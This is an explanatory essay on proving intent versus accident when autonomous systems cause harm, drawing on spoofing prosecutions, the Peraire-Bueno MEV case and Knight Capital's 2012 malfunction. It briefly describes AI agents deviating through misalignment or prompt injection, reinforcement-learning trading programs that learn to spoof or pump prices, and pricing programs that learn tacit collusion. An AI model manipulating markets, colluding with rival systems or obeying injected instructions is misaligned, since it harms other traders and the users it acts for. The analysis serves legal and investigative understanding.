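# Telling deliberate harm from accident when an autonomous system is the proximate cause

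## What does an investigator have to find out when a machine did the damage?

Autonomous systems trade shares, drive cars and do office work, and they sometimes cause harm. The newest include AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools, such as by running code or sending messages, with little step-by-step instruction. When an autonomous system does damage, its last action is usually the proximate cause, meaning the cause close enough to the harm to count in law. But a machine is not legally a person who can owe duties or commit crimes. An investigator therefore has to work back from the machine's action to the people around it, above all the operator (the person or company running the system at the time) and the developer who built it.

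The scale of an event evidently reveals little about whether anyone meant it. In two cases from American markets, the accidental burst of orders was larger than the deliberate one. In 2011 a program that the commodities trader Michael Coscia had commissioned placed over 450,000 large orders, designed to be cancelled before anyone could trade on them. A jury convicted him, he received 36 months in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict (Ripple, 2017, *USA v. Michael Coscia*). On 1 August 2012 an automated router at the brokerage Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes while filling 212. The market regulator, the SEC (2013), traced this to a faulty installation of new code. The error cost Knight more than $460 million, and the firm paid a $12 million penalty for inadequate safeguards.

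### Five rival explanations

Behind an event of this kind lies one of five explanations, or a mixture of them:

1. The operator steered the system to do the harm.
2. The operator foresaw the harm, or a serious risk of it, and let the system run.
3. Someone was careless, and missed a danger that a sensible person would have noticed.
4. The system failed in a way that nobody should have foreseen.
5. A third party interfered with the system or with the material it works from.

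Evidence for one of these possibilities rarely rules out the others. A software fault that looks like an accident may be one that somebody knew about and left in place. Proof of tampering clears the operator of steering the system, though perhaps not of failing to secure it. AI agents add further possibilities. Krook (2026) writes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent may depart from its user's request through misalignment (it pursues something other than what people set it to do), simple error, or prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them.

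Whether the harm was deliberate can also depend on whose actions the investigator is examining. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, imagines a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals for military targets. The enemy army, unaware of this, switches the system on and it strikes civilians. The strike is an accident on the army's part but deliberate on the specialist's, and Coco thinks it could count as a war crime that the specialist committed directly, much as if by pulling a trigger.

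### Four states of mind and one robot

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that a criminal offence requires. The *Model Penal Code*, a template published by the American Law Institute in 1962 and used by many US states, divides it into four grades. People act with purpose when causing the result is their "conscious object", and with knowledge when they are aware that the result is "practically certain". They act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Recklessness and negligence also require a "gross deviation" from the conduct of a law-abiding or reasonable person, so a lapse that would lose a civil suit may not be serious enough to be a crime.

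Suppose a delivery robot drives along a pavement at dusk and hits a woman in a dark coat, breaking her hip, because its camera detects dark clothing poorly in low light. If the dispatcher knew of the flaw, had quarrelled with the woman, and chose that street at that hour so that the robot would hit her, he acted with purpose. Now suppose he had no quarrel with anyone, but the robot had hit someone on every previous evening run down that crowded street, and he sent it again because the parcels were late. He did not want anyone hurt but was practically certain that someone would be, which the Code calls knowledge.

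If he had instead read two reports of near misses and decided to take the risk, he was reckless. If the reports sat unopened in his inbox, and any competent dispatcher would have read them, he was at most negligent. If the camera had passed every reasonable test and the flaw appeared only in lighting that nobody had encountered before, he had no culpable state of mind. The robot's speed, route and failure to brake are the same in all these versions.

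Some of the Code's finer rules fit machines particularly well. A purpose still counts when it is conditional, unless the condition removes the harm that the offence exists to prevent. This matters because software consists largely of conditions. A dispatcher who tells the robot to keep going only if a certain woman is in its path cannot use that condition as a defence. When an offence requires knowledge of an existing fact, such as that a camera is broken, it is enough to be aware of a high probability that the fact is true, unless the person actually believes it is not. This rule applies to a dispatcher who suspects that the camera is broken and deliberately avoids checking. The doctrine of wilful blindness may also apply. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, describes it as deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful.

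When a statute names no state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness, and proof of a more culpable state of mind always satisfies a lower requirement. Much therefore depends on whether the operator actually saw the risk. Just Security's guide compares two older prosecutions on this point. Marjorie Knoller's dogs killed a neighbour after about thirty earlier incidents and repeated warnings, and the California Supreme Court held that her murder charge required awareness that she was endangering another person's life. A dog is a fair comparison for an autonomous system because it too chooses its own movements. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide over a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto, on the theory that executives knew of the defect and put savings first, but the jury acquitted. Warnings on file can support a case of recklessness, but a jury may still find that the company's response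 was not criminal.

The mental state that must be proved also depends on the court. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, Coco notes, whereas the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians. A general who deploys an autonomous weapon after hearing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters might therefore be guilty under one body of law but not the other. The Model Penal Code requires no guilty mind for minor violations, or for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended that.

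### How sure the court has to be

The same facts can also lead to different outcomes because courts require different degrees of certainty. In most American civil cases, a claim succeeds if it is "more probably true than not true", in the words of the model jury instructions from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Some civil claims need "clear and convincing" evidence, which the Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof* explains as evidence that produces a firm belief that the claim is highly probable. Criminal prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt (Public.Law, *standard of proof*, American entry).

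Suppose the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that the dispatcher had read the near-miss reports. A civil jury could properly find that he had. A criminal jury should not convict him of recklessness on that evidence, even though courts avoid putting a figure on reasonable doubt. An acquittal may therefore mean only that the prosecution could not rule out an accident, and does not establish that the collision was one.

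Nobody can observe a past state of mind, and few people write theirs down, so most proof of intent is circumstantial. The Ninth Circuit's *1.12 Direct and Circumstantial Evidence* defines such evidence as proof of facts "from which you could find another fact", and under it, the law gives circumstantial evidence no less weight than direct testimony. The companion instruction for criminal trials, *6.8 Direct and Circumstantial Evidence*, uses the example of a wet pavement in the morning, which suggests that it rained overnight but could equally be explained by a garden hose left running. When a machine did the damage, the investigator has to look for other explanations, such as software faults and outside tampering. A single fact seldom proves intent. In Coscia's appeal, Judge Ripple accepted that no one piece of evidence had to establish spoofing (placing orders that one intends, when placing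 them, to cancel before they trade), and upheld the conviction on the evidence taken together.

### Acting through an unwitting instrument

A person who meant the harm cannot escape liability just because a machine performed the last act. Criminal law settled this long before computers, through the innocent-agent or innocent-instrumentality doctrine. *Accomplice Liability*, a textbook chapter, says that at common law, someone who has the mens rea for an offence and commits it through a non-human agent, or a human one who is not culpable, counts as the person who committed it. In the chapter's example, a man who trains his dog to fetch the neighbour's newspaper every morning is the thief. The same holds if he tells an acquaintance that he owns the neighbour's lawn mower and asks the acquaintance to bring it over, because the acquaintance does not intend to steal anything.

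American federal law reaches the same result by statute. Under the United States Code's *Principals* (2011), anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if he did it himself is punishable as a principal, and the official note to the section mentions an "innocent agent or instrumentality". Coco objects to stretching the international version of the rule, perpetration "through another person", to cover AI. On this view, an AI system is itself an instrument rather than a person used as one, so whoever uses it is the direct perpetrator. Coco concedes that this makes little difference, since the human is a perpetrator either way.

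AI agents can add steps between a user and the harm. Krook describes agents that hire people through online labour platforms to carry out physical errands. A user may set an agent to work, and the agent may pay a courier who does not know that the parcel is part of a crime. The courier's ignorance protects the courier, but not a user who planned the crime.

The doctrine attributes the machine's act to a person, but it cannot supply a state of mind that the person never had. If a user asks for something lawful and the agent commits a crime while carrying out the request, there is an act to attribute but, so far, no guilty mind.

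### The system's aim, the operator's wish and the developer's knowledge

It is safer for an investigator to ask separately what the system's behaviour was aimed at, what the operator wanted, and what the developer knew. Answering the first question does not settle who is to blame, although people often speak of what "the AI intended" as though it did.

A system's functional intent is the outcome its behaviour aims at, whatever any human wanted. The system does not have to be conscious to have it. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) treats functional intent as a pattern of behaviour, with features such as a stable objective and persistence after interruption, and argues that design choices such as memory and planning depth determine how strongly a system shows it. Other researchers have looked for exact definitions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates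 the effects a system pursues from its accidental side effects, and uses the system's own model of the world to decide which effects are intended. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) cautions that a narrow definition lets unacceptable outcomes pass as side effects, so it adds a category for harms that an actor foresees but does not want.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) suggests that whether an algorithm acted with intent might inform a court about its owner's complicity. This evidence is uncertain because either the machine or its operator can have harmful intent without the other. The dispatcher who sent the robot down a particular street to injure an enemy had a criminal purpose, but the robot's functional intent was harmless because it was heading for a delivery address and the collision was a side effect of its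 route. Conversely, a robot rewarded for fast delivery might learn that people jump aside when it nudges them. It would then aim for contact as a means to its goal, even though its operator wanted only punctual parcels and had never seen it happen. If the developer saw this behaviour during trials and left it out of the manual, the developer may be the most culpable person, despite having been nowhere near the street.

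*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, alongside its predictive capacity and safety features. Courts would then trace these characteristics back to the developers, deployers and users whose choices shaped them. This tracing is essential because, without it, courts using the proxy would clear the dispatcher who wanted revenge and implicate the one who wanted punctuality.

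### Why autonomy weakens the inference from act to intention

Ordinarily the act itself is strong evidence of intent. A man who swings a hammer at a window almost certainly meant to break it, because he controls his arm. With an autonomous system, other decisions come between the person and the result. In an example from Mukherjee and Chang, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches subordinate agents that copy protected material on a vast scale. The user may have wanted only a report, or may have hoped for the copying and deliberately avoided asking for it, and the request is equally consistent with both. Investigators can't always settle the matter by running the request again, because generative models often respond differently to the same input, according to Just Security.

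How much the inference weakens depends on the system. Coscia's program followed fixed rules for cancelling orders, and those rules came close to a written statement of his plan. A system that develops its own methods leaves no such statement. Some scholars Coco cites reply that people can still be responsible for what an autonomous system does, because they define how it functions. That seems right about causation, but it doesn't show what those people foresaw.

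Writers on the subject use the term "responsibility gap" for harm that nobody answers for. Chiappetta and Mahari describe developers who lack the required mental state and users who are too far removed from the decisions. The term covers two situations that an investigator should distinguish, because better evidence can close the gap only in the second. In the first, nobody had a culpable state of mind, and a criminal court is right to convict nobody. In the second, somebody did, but the machine's autonomy has hidden it.

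An investigator can learn what someone asked the system to do from its instructions, settings and code, and the people who wrote them can testify to what the client wanted. Trading records show whether a pattern recurred thousands of times or appeared only once, on the morning after an update. A car's event data recorder stores speed, pedal positions and similar data for the seconds around a crash. An AI agent may leave a transcript of its instructions, reasoning text, tool calls and results. Tests on the system can show whether the harm follows from its normal objective or needs an unusual trigger. The results help in assessing functional intent and tampering, but by themselves they are weak evidence of what the operator wanted. To establish that, investigators look at messages between people, the warnings they received, and who stood to gain.

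An investigator also has to find out what people did once they noticed the harm. On Coco's reading of international law, a user may be guilty by omission if they realise that a system is behaving unlawfully, have a duty to stop it and choose to let it run, even if the behaviour began by accident.

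## How have prosecutors proved intent through a trading algorithm?

Financial markets have produced some of the most detailed evidence of what a person intended a program to do. Exchanges record orders and cancellations, so investigators can see exactly what the program did. Spoofing, which Congress made an offence in 2010, depends almost entirely on the trader's state of mind. Placing an order and cancelling it are both lawful unless the trader planned the cancellation from the start. A prosecutor therefore has to show what the trader intended when the order was placed, even if a program cancelled it a few milliseconds later.

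In the Coscia appeal, Judge Ripple explained the method with an imaginary corn trader. The trader deals in futures, contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. He wants to buy at $3.00 a bushel when the market price is $3.05. He places a small order to buy at $3.00, then large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on down. The market seems full of sellers, the price drops, and his small order trades at $3.00. Within milliseconds he cancels the large orders, which could have cost him a great deal if anyone had accepted them. To sell the corn at $3.10, he does the same in reverse, with large buy orders at rising prices.

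Coscia had a developer, Jeremiah Park, write two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and ran them for about ten weeks from August 2011. In one round of copper futures trading, he offered to sell five contracts above the market price, at 32755 in the exchange's price units. He then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. The price rose and the five contracts sold. To buy five back for less, he placed a small order to buy at 32750 and large orders to sell 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765. The price fell almost at once, he bought his five contracts, and the program cancelled the large orders.

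The whole round took about two-thirds of a second and gained Coscia one tick, the smallest step in the price, on five contracts. He earned $1.4 million by repeating the process tens of thousands of times, so an average round brought in at most about $140. Someone who saw only one round could not have distinguished it from a lucky trade.

Trading on these exchanges is anonymous, so the prosecution also had to show which orders were Coscia's. Both sides agreed on the user identities that he and the traders working for him had used, but they disputed what he meant by the orders.

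### The evidence against Coscia

The jury could draw on the program's rules, its developer's testimony, the order records and Coscia's explanations. Each allowed an innocent interpretation, but it was hard to find one that fit them all.

The program withdrew the large orders after a set time, usually some milliseconds. It also withdrew them if another trader took part of a large order, or if the small order traded in full. A time limit is normal in fast trading. It is odder to withdraw an order to buy because an order to sell has just gone through, but a trader might do so if he wanted only one of the two trades. The rule about partial trades was the most damaging, because someone who wants to sell fifty contracts and has just sold ten has no obvious reason to withdraw the other forty. The program had no comparable rule for Coscia's small orders.

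A trader who cancels orders by hand can say that he changed his mind. That explanation is harder to give for Coscia's cancellations, because his program's rules existed before any of the orders did. But code alone can't show who wanted the rules written that way. A developer may misunderstand a client, or add a rule to limit losses without considering how it will look to a jury.

Park's testimony dealt with most of that doubt. He said that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were there to "pump" the market. Park understood this to mean that Coscia wanted other traders' algorithms to react. This was evidence of what Coscia wanted as well as what the programs were built to do. On its own, however, it would have been one man's memory and interpretation of conversations held more than four years before the trial. It also couldn't show that Coscia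 used the programs as he had described them.

The order records showed Coscia's intent. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the charges arose, 35.61% of his small orders traded but only 0.08% of his large ones, so a small order was roughly 445 times as likely to trade. He also used the programs on the Intercontinental Exchange, where 0.5% of his 24,814 large orders traded, against about 52% of his 6,782 small ones. Prosecutors did not charge him for his trading there. John Redman, a compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange, testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. Coscia was the only person Redman had looked at in that period who had a different rate for each size.

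Other comparisons supported the same conclusion. The average order Coscia showed to the market was about sixteen times as large as his average filled order, an order-to-fill ratio of about 1,600%. Other traders' ratios ranged from 91% to 264%. Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders.

High cancellation rates alone would not have been enough. Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. If that figure is right, one cancelled order is almost worthless as evidence, because an ordinary firm would have cancelled it 98 times in 100 and Coscia nearly 100 times in 100. A long enough record would show that the two rates differ, but the difference might only mean that he was more cautious than most, or that his prices were less attractive. In *CP Stone Fort Holdings v. Doe*, a 2016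 civil case that Ripple discusses, a court had already refused to accept that traders who cancel some of their orders can never have intended to execute them.

The difference in how often Coscia's own large and small orders were cancelled was stronger evidence, because the same programs placed both sizes in the same markets within the same second. A general habit of cancelling would have affected both. A programming fault could still have caused the difference, and a badly chosen comparison group can mislead, but a fault was unlikely because the records showed the programs cancelling orders as their rules specified.

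Coscia himself ruled out accident. In a deposition for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the regulator of these markets, he said he had watched the screen and noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other. He had therefore made a program to create "lopsided markets", which he expected to make other people trade. This was not a confession, because noticing how a market behaves is lawful and he never said that he had meant to cancel every large order.

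The weak point was Coscia's answer about the cancellation rules. When the regulator asked why only the large orders were protected from being filled, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said that this reduced risk and that he had thought it common sense. An order for fifty contracts does expose a trader to more risk than an order for five. But a trader worried about that risk could have ordered fewer contracts, and Coscia's explanation didn't account for why he needed the large orders at all.

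Traders on the other side of Coscia's trades also testified. One said that his firm had lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and another that his had lost $10,000 in an hour. Losses like these prove harm but are not direct evidence of intent, since a malfunctioning program could also have caused them. They mattered more to the separate charge of commodities fraud, which required prosecutors to show that the scheme could influence the people it targeted. Traders described how the large orders had misled their algorithms and led firms to fill the small ones.

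Ripple's court asked only whether any rational jury could have convicted on this evidence, viewed in the light most favourable to the prosecution, and found that one "easily" could.

### Orders that might trade and orders that never should

Coscia also challenged the law itself, arguing that if the crime is intending to cancel an order, nothing separates a spoofer from the many traders who place conditional orders. A stop-loss order sells a holding once its price reaches a set level. A fill-or-kill order must trade in full immediately or be cancelled. An iceberg order hides its full size by entering the market in pieces. All three are lawful, and the first two may never lead to a trade.

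Ripple answered that people who place such orders want them to trade if the right conditions arise, while a spoofer never wants them to trade. On this view, Coscia placed his large orders with "the present intent to always cancel", rather than a plan to cancel them only in some circumstances.

The distinction is sound, but it is less clear in code than in the opinion, because Coscia's program also cancelled orders under set conditions. His conditions, however, covered nearly everything that could happen. The program cancelled the large orders if the small order traded, if somebody began to take a large order, or, if neither happened, when a timer ran out within milliseconds. A large order could trade only if another trader took it before the program reacted. An investigator reading a trading program should therefore ask whether its author would have been pleased to see the order trade in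 any realistic circumstances. There plainly are such circumstances for a fill-or-kill order, but it is hard to think of any for Coscia's large orders.

Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have accepted them, thousands of trades resulted, and he at times had up to $50 million at risk. He relied on *United States v. Radley*, a 2009 case in which the court found that propane traders had misled nobody, because they were willing and able to honour their bids and did so when others accepted. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard Coscia's case, rejected the comparison because Coscia, unlike the propane traders, had built a program to avoid the trades he was offering. The alleged deception was making the market appear to have buyers and sellers that it did not have, and this did not depend on the orders being unenforceable.

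### What a developer has to know

Park appears in the opinion as a witness, but his position raises the question of when someone who makes a tool shares the guilt of the person who uses it. A developer who only writes the software doesn't place the orders that constitute spoofing, so prosecutors would normally have to pursue the developer as an accomplice. American law generally requires an accomplice to have meant to help with the crime, and knowing that a customer could misuse a product is usually not enough.

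A developer may learn very little from a list of functions. The timer that withdraws an order after a few milliseconds could serve a lawful strategy, since a fill-or-kill order needs something similar. A request to cancel whenever a trade begins should make an experienced developer curious. If the client explains that the orders are decoys, the developer knows what the functions are for. The important evidence is therefore what the client told the developer, and when. Messages between the two can incriminate both of them, or can show that the developer built an ordinary tool to an ordinary specification and that the client kept the plan to himself.

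This gives a developer who understood the plan a strong reason to describe it as the client's idea. Park's account was persuasive partly because the jury could check it against the code and the order records. A developer's claim that a client wanted a decoy would be less persuasive if the program had treated large and small orders alike.

### Spoofing without a program to read

Two later cases show what evidence prosecutors use when there may be no algorithm to examine. On 20 August 2025, the Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions of three former JPMorgan precious-metals traders in *United States v. Smith*. The law firm Quinn Emanuel mentions no trading algorithm in its account of the case, but it reports that the defendants grew angry when others filled their spoof orders before they could cancel them, which suggests that they were cancelling by hand.

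The evidence of intent came from colleagues, who testified that the defendants had taught them how to spoof. After compliance officials warned traders to stop because regulators were investigating, one defendant exclaimed, "There goes the business." One also coached a witness before a compliance review to remember that "every order we placed, we intended to trade". The anger, like Coscia's rule about partial trades, was evidence that the trader did not want anyone to accept the deal he had offered to the market.

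One of the three, whom the government tried separately, admitted the trading pattern but said he hadn't realised it was wrong. He wanted the judge to tell the jury that good faith was a defence to fraud. The Seventh Circuit held that the judge did not have to, because proving fraud already requires proving a lack of good faith. His defence distinguishes whether a trader meant to cancel his orders from whether he meant to cheat, which investigators can easily confuse. Order records are much better evidence of intent to cancel than of intent to cheat. Coaching a witness is evidence of intent to cheat, since people rarely rehearse a cover story for something they believe is acceptable.

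*Smith* also settled, at least in that circuit, that spoofing can be wire fraud. The court reasoned that an order conveys "an intent to trade", which is false if the trader privately means to cancel. Quinn Emanuel, writing with defence lawyers in mind, called this possibly "oversimplistic". The defendants would have had to honour any spoof order that someone accepted, so the firm doubted that the orders were false statements. Coscia had made much the same point about his own orders. This is a reasonable objection to calling a spoof order a lie, but it is weaker against the anti-spoofing provision, which makes it an offence to place an order intending to cancel it, even if the order is binding.

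In June 2026 Mingran Wang, a fund founder, pleaded guilty to securities fraud over more than 3,000 instances of spoofing between October 2021 and November 2024. He traded in American depositary receipts, which are certificates that represent shares in foreign companies, and chose rarely traded ones, where a few orders were enough to move the price. He made about $1.3 million, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ and SEC Bring Parallel Spoofing Actions Against Fund Founder* (2026). The law firm's memo does not mention an algorithm, and the spoofing averaged about four instances a trading day, which one person could manage by hand.

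The government alleged that Wang placed the false orders through one brokerage and the genuine ones through another, often in an account in his wife's name. That would have prevented a comparison like Redman's, because neither broker could see both kinds of order. Investigators reported finding notes on his computer in which he wrote that the "most important thing is to hide" and advised himself to "randomize the pattern as much as possible". In other notes, he outlined a cover story and considered claiming not to know what spoofing was.

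Wang's notes show the risk of relying on order patterns. The evidence against Coscia was so striking partly because he made no effort to vary what his programs did. A spoofer who follows Wang's advice gives up some profit but is much harder to detect statistically. If he automates the advice, he leaves behind the randomising code, which would also need an explanation. That explanation could be innocent, since traders also disguise their orders to hide lawful strategies from competitors.

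### A deliberate exploit that was not fraud

In all these cases, proving that the trader had planned the harm was nearly enough to prove the crime. A ruling of 16 November 2026 shows that such proof can fall well short. Prosecutors had accused Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two MIT-educated brothers, of taking about $25 million from other people's trading bots in 12 seconds. Judge Jessica Clarke, in New York, acquitted them, although hardly anyone suggested that they had done it by accident.

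The brothers operated on Ethereum, a blockchain, or public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions. Participants called validators check new transactions and add them to the ledger in batches, or blocks. Traders can profit from the order of transactions within a block. A sandwich bot, for example, looks for someone's pending purchase, buys just before it, and sells just after it has pushed up the price. Many validators use a program called MEV-Boost, which lets them leave the ordering to specialised block builders. A go-between called a relay passes the finished block from the builder to the validator.

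Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, describes the scheme. In April 2023 the brothers placed eight bait transactions to attract sandwich bots, and the bots built their trades around these. The validator then signed a block header, a summary of the block's contents, with two important fields falsely set to zero. The relay did not check those fields and released the block's contents. The brothers could then see the bots' trades before they were final, and substituted their own transactions. In one example from the trial, a bot had swapped $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25 when the brothers interrupted its sequence.

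Prosecutors said the brothers had spent months preparing this, and charged them with wire fraud and related conspiracies. The case went to a jury in the autumn of 2025. After a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, the jurors could not agree (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025). *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*, an opinion piece in Blockworks, described the jury's task as deciding "not what had happened, but who, if anyone, was defrauded".

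Prosecutors argued that the brothers had deceived the bots' operators by presenting themselves as an "honest validator". It is hard to say what honesty requires on a network of competing programs. The advocacy group Coin Center argued in its *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno's Objections* that aggressive competition is part of honest participation, and pointed out that Ethereum has its own penalties for validators who break certain rules, such as the rule against producing conflicting blocks. Prosecutors wanted the jury to apply a broader idea of honesty than the one the software enforced. Under their view, a validator could commit fraud by breaking unwritten expectations, while Coin Center's view would leave the victims with no legal protection beyond what the network's designers had thought to include.

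Clarke decided the case on narrower ground. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, which is a false statement that could influence its recipient. The zeros in the header were false, but Clarke found that they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". Toon (2026), in *Code is Law*, quotes her as accepting that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design, but she called Ethereum "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". Without a material misrepresentation there was no wire fraud, and the money-laundering charge also failed because it depended on the proceeds of fraud.

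When the recipient of a lie is a machine, a court can judge with unusual precision whether the lie was material. A human victim has to testify about what he would have done had he known the truth, and he may be mistaken or self-serving. A relay's code either reads a field or ignores it. The result can still seem strange, because the brothers benefited from the relay's failure to check the data. But because the relay ignored the false data, the data did not affect what it did, even if the brothers meant it to.

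The bait transactions are harder to distinguish from Coscia's decoys, since both were placed to provoke a reaction from other people's algorithms, and both succeeded. The main difference is in the market's rules. Congress's anti-spoofing provision expressly forbids orders on registered exchanges that the trader intends to cancel. According to *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Clarke found no misrepresentation in the brothers' transactions and noted that they "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". *Smith* treats an order on a regulated exchange as an implied statement that the trader wants to trade, but Clarke was unwilling to read a similar statement into a transaction on Ethereum.

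Toon reports that she compared the case with that of Avraham Eisenberg, who exploited the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets in 2022. A jury convicted Eisenberg, but a judge in the same New York court overturned the verdict in May 2025. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the verdict was overturned because prosecutors had not sufficiently tied his trading to New York and had not proved a false statement that could support wire fraud. Both rulings make it risky to charge the exploitation of badly designed software as fraud, even with overwhelming evidence of planning.

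Like the court in Coscia's appeal, Clarke read the evidence in the light most favourable to the government. Even on that reading, the brothers' months of preparation proved only that they had meant to do what they did. She expressly left open whether their conduct was "right or moral" and whether it broke a law that prosecutors had not charged.

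## What if a trading program misbehaves without being told to?

Unlike the programs in the trading cases so far, Knight Capital's did something nobody had planned. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the morning's events in enough detail to serve as a model of an accident. It begins with code that the firm had stopped using nine years before the incident.

### How Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes

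Knight's router took each customer's order (the parent order) and sent it to the exchanges as one or more smaller child orders. An old function called Power Peg had once done this job, with a counter that stopped it when the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg.

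In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg so that the flag would start the new function instead. But a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and no written procedure required a colleague to check the work.

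On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which had lost its counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. While the market was open, Knight's staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which caused flagged orders to start Power Peg there too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had made unwanted trades in 154 stocks. Its loss came from the resulting positions, which were about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning.

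Several facts suggest that nobody intended the harm. Knight was the main victim, and nobody at the firm had an obvious way to profit. That isn't conclusive, because an employee can sabotage an employer. The SEC also noted that some other traders got better prices than they otherwise would have, and a suspicious investigator would check whether any of them had links to Knight's staff. The old code is better evidence of an accident, because it explains the unwanted orders without anyone having intended them. The botched repair is stronger evidence still, because anyone on the repair team who knew about the eighth server is unlikely to have removed the good code from the other seven unless they wanted to make things worse.

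The missed warnings are harder to interpret. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", and nobody had acted on them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. As with the near-miss reports in the delivery-robot example, it matters a good deal whether anyone read them and understood the danger.

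### Why the SEC penalised an accident

The SEC did not have to show that anyone wanted the trades. Its 2010 market access rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. Knight was the first firm the SEC pursued under the rule.

Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't linked to anything that could stop the trading. Senior staff watched the positions grow on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits. Knight had also had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way.

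The order describes Knight's violations as wilful. A footnote explains that in securities law this means only that a person "knows what he is doing", whether or not he knows that he is breaking a rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### How a program can learn to mislead

Knight's router malfunctioned, but a program that learns can do something nobody asked for while working exactly as its designers intended. In reinforcement learning, the designers choose a reward, such as profit, and the program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to earn more of it.

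Suppose a firm trains a program to place and cancel orders and rewards it only for profit. At first its orders are more or less random. In some rounds it happens to have a large buy order standing while it is selling a few shares. Other traders' algorithms react to the apparent demand, the price rises, and the small sale earns more. Training makes that combination more common. In other rounds somebody accepts the large order and the program loses money, so training makes it cancel large orders sooner. After enough rounds, it regularly places large orders, cancels them before they trade, and profits from the reaction. This is the same scheme Coscia used, although no client asked for decoy orders and no developer programmed them.

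Simulations suggest that a trading program can learn to manipulate a market without being told to. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes one in which a program trained only to maximise profit learned to spoof, provided it could place and cancel orders at chosen prices. Some experiments gave the program more help. As Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo point out in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026), a 2016 study included spoofing among the actions its program could choose. Such a study can show when spoofing is profitable, but not whether a program would discover it on its own.

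Their study concerns a different trick, the pump-and-dump, in which a trader drives up a price by buying and then sells at the top. In their simulated market, a trade of *v* shares permanently moves the price by θ|*v*|^δ, up for a purchase and down for a sale, where θ sets the scale and δ is 0.1. Because 10^0.1 is about 1.26, a trade ten times as large moves the price only 26% more. Twenty small purchases therefore push the price up much further than one big sale of the same number of shares pushes it down. A separate cost, which rises with the square of the trade's size, limits how far the trader can take this.

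The learner trained for 500 rounds of 21 steps. Its only inputs were the time, the price and its own holdings, and it had to finish each round with no shares. At first it mixed buying and selling, but it eventually settled on buying for 20 steps and selling everything on the last. In 1,000 new simulations at moderate volatility, it made a small but statistically significant profit. It also did better than a conventional program that had the correct equations but had to estimate their parameters from as many as 5,000 simulated orders.

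Two details weaken the result as evidence about real markets. When Tsaknaki and colleagues set the volatility to a level estimated from Microsoft's shares in 2018, the profit was no longer distinguishable from luck. The reward formula also influenced the direction of the learner's scheme. It gave credit for buying at each step, and when the researchers reversed the sign, the learner learned to sell first. Nobody had told it to pump the price, but the researchers' formula had pushed it in that direction. In a real investigation, the reward formula and any earlier drafts of it would be among the first things to ask for.

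A dishonest trader can also use machine learning to hide his intent. He can train a program in a simulated market where decoy orders are profitable and keep the version that places them, so the code contains no incriminating rule. The lack of such a rule is therefore weak evidence of innocence. Investigators would want to know why he chose that simulated market and what he said about the versions he discarded.

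### How rival programs can learn to hold back

Programs can also learn not to undercut each other. Suppose two shops use pricing programs that each record the other's last price. If one program cuts its price, its shop gains customers for a day, but the other program may respond with its own cut, and both shops then earn less. A program that gives enough weight to future profit can learn to keep its price high as long as its rival does.

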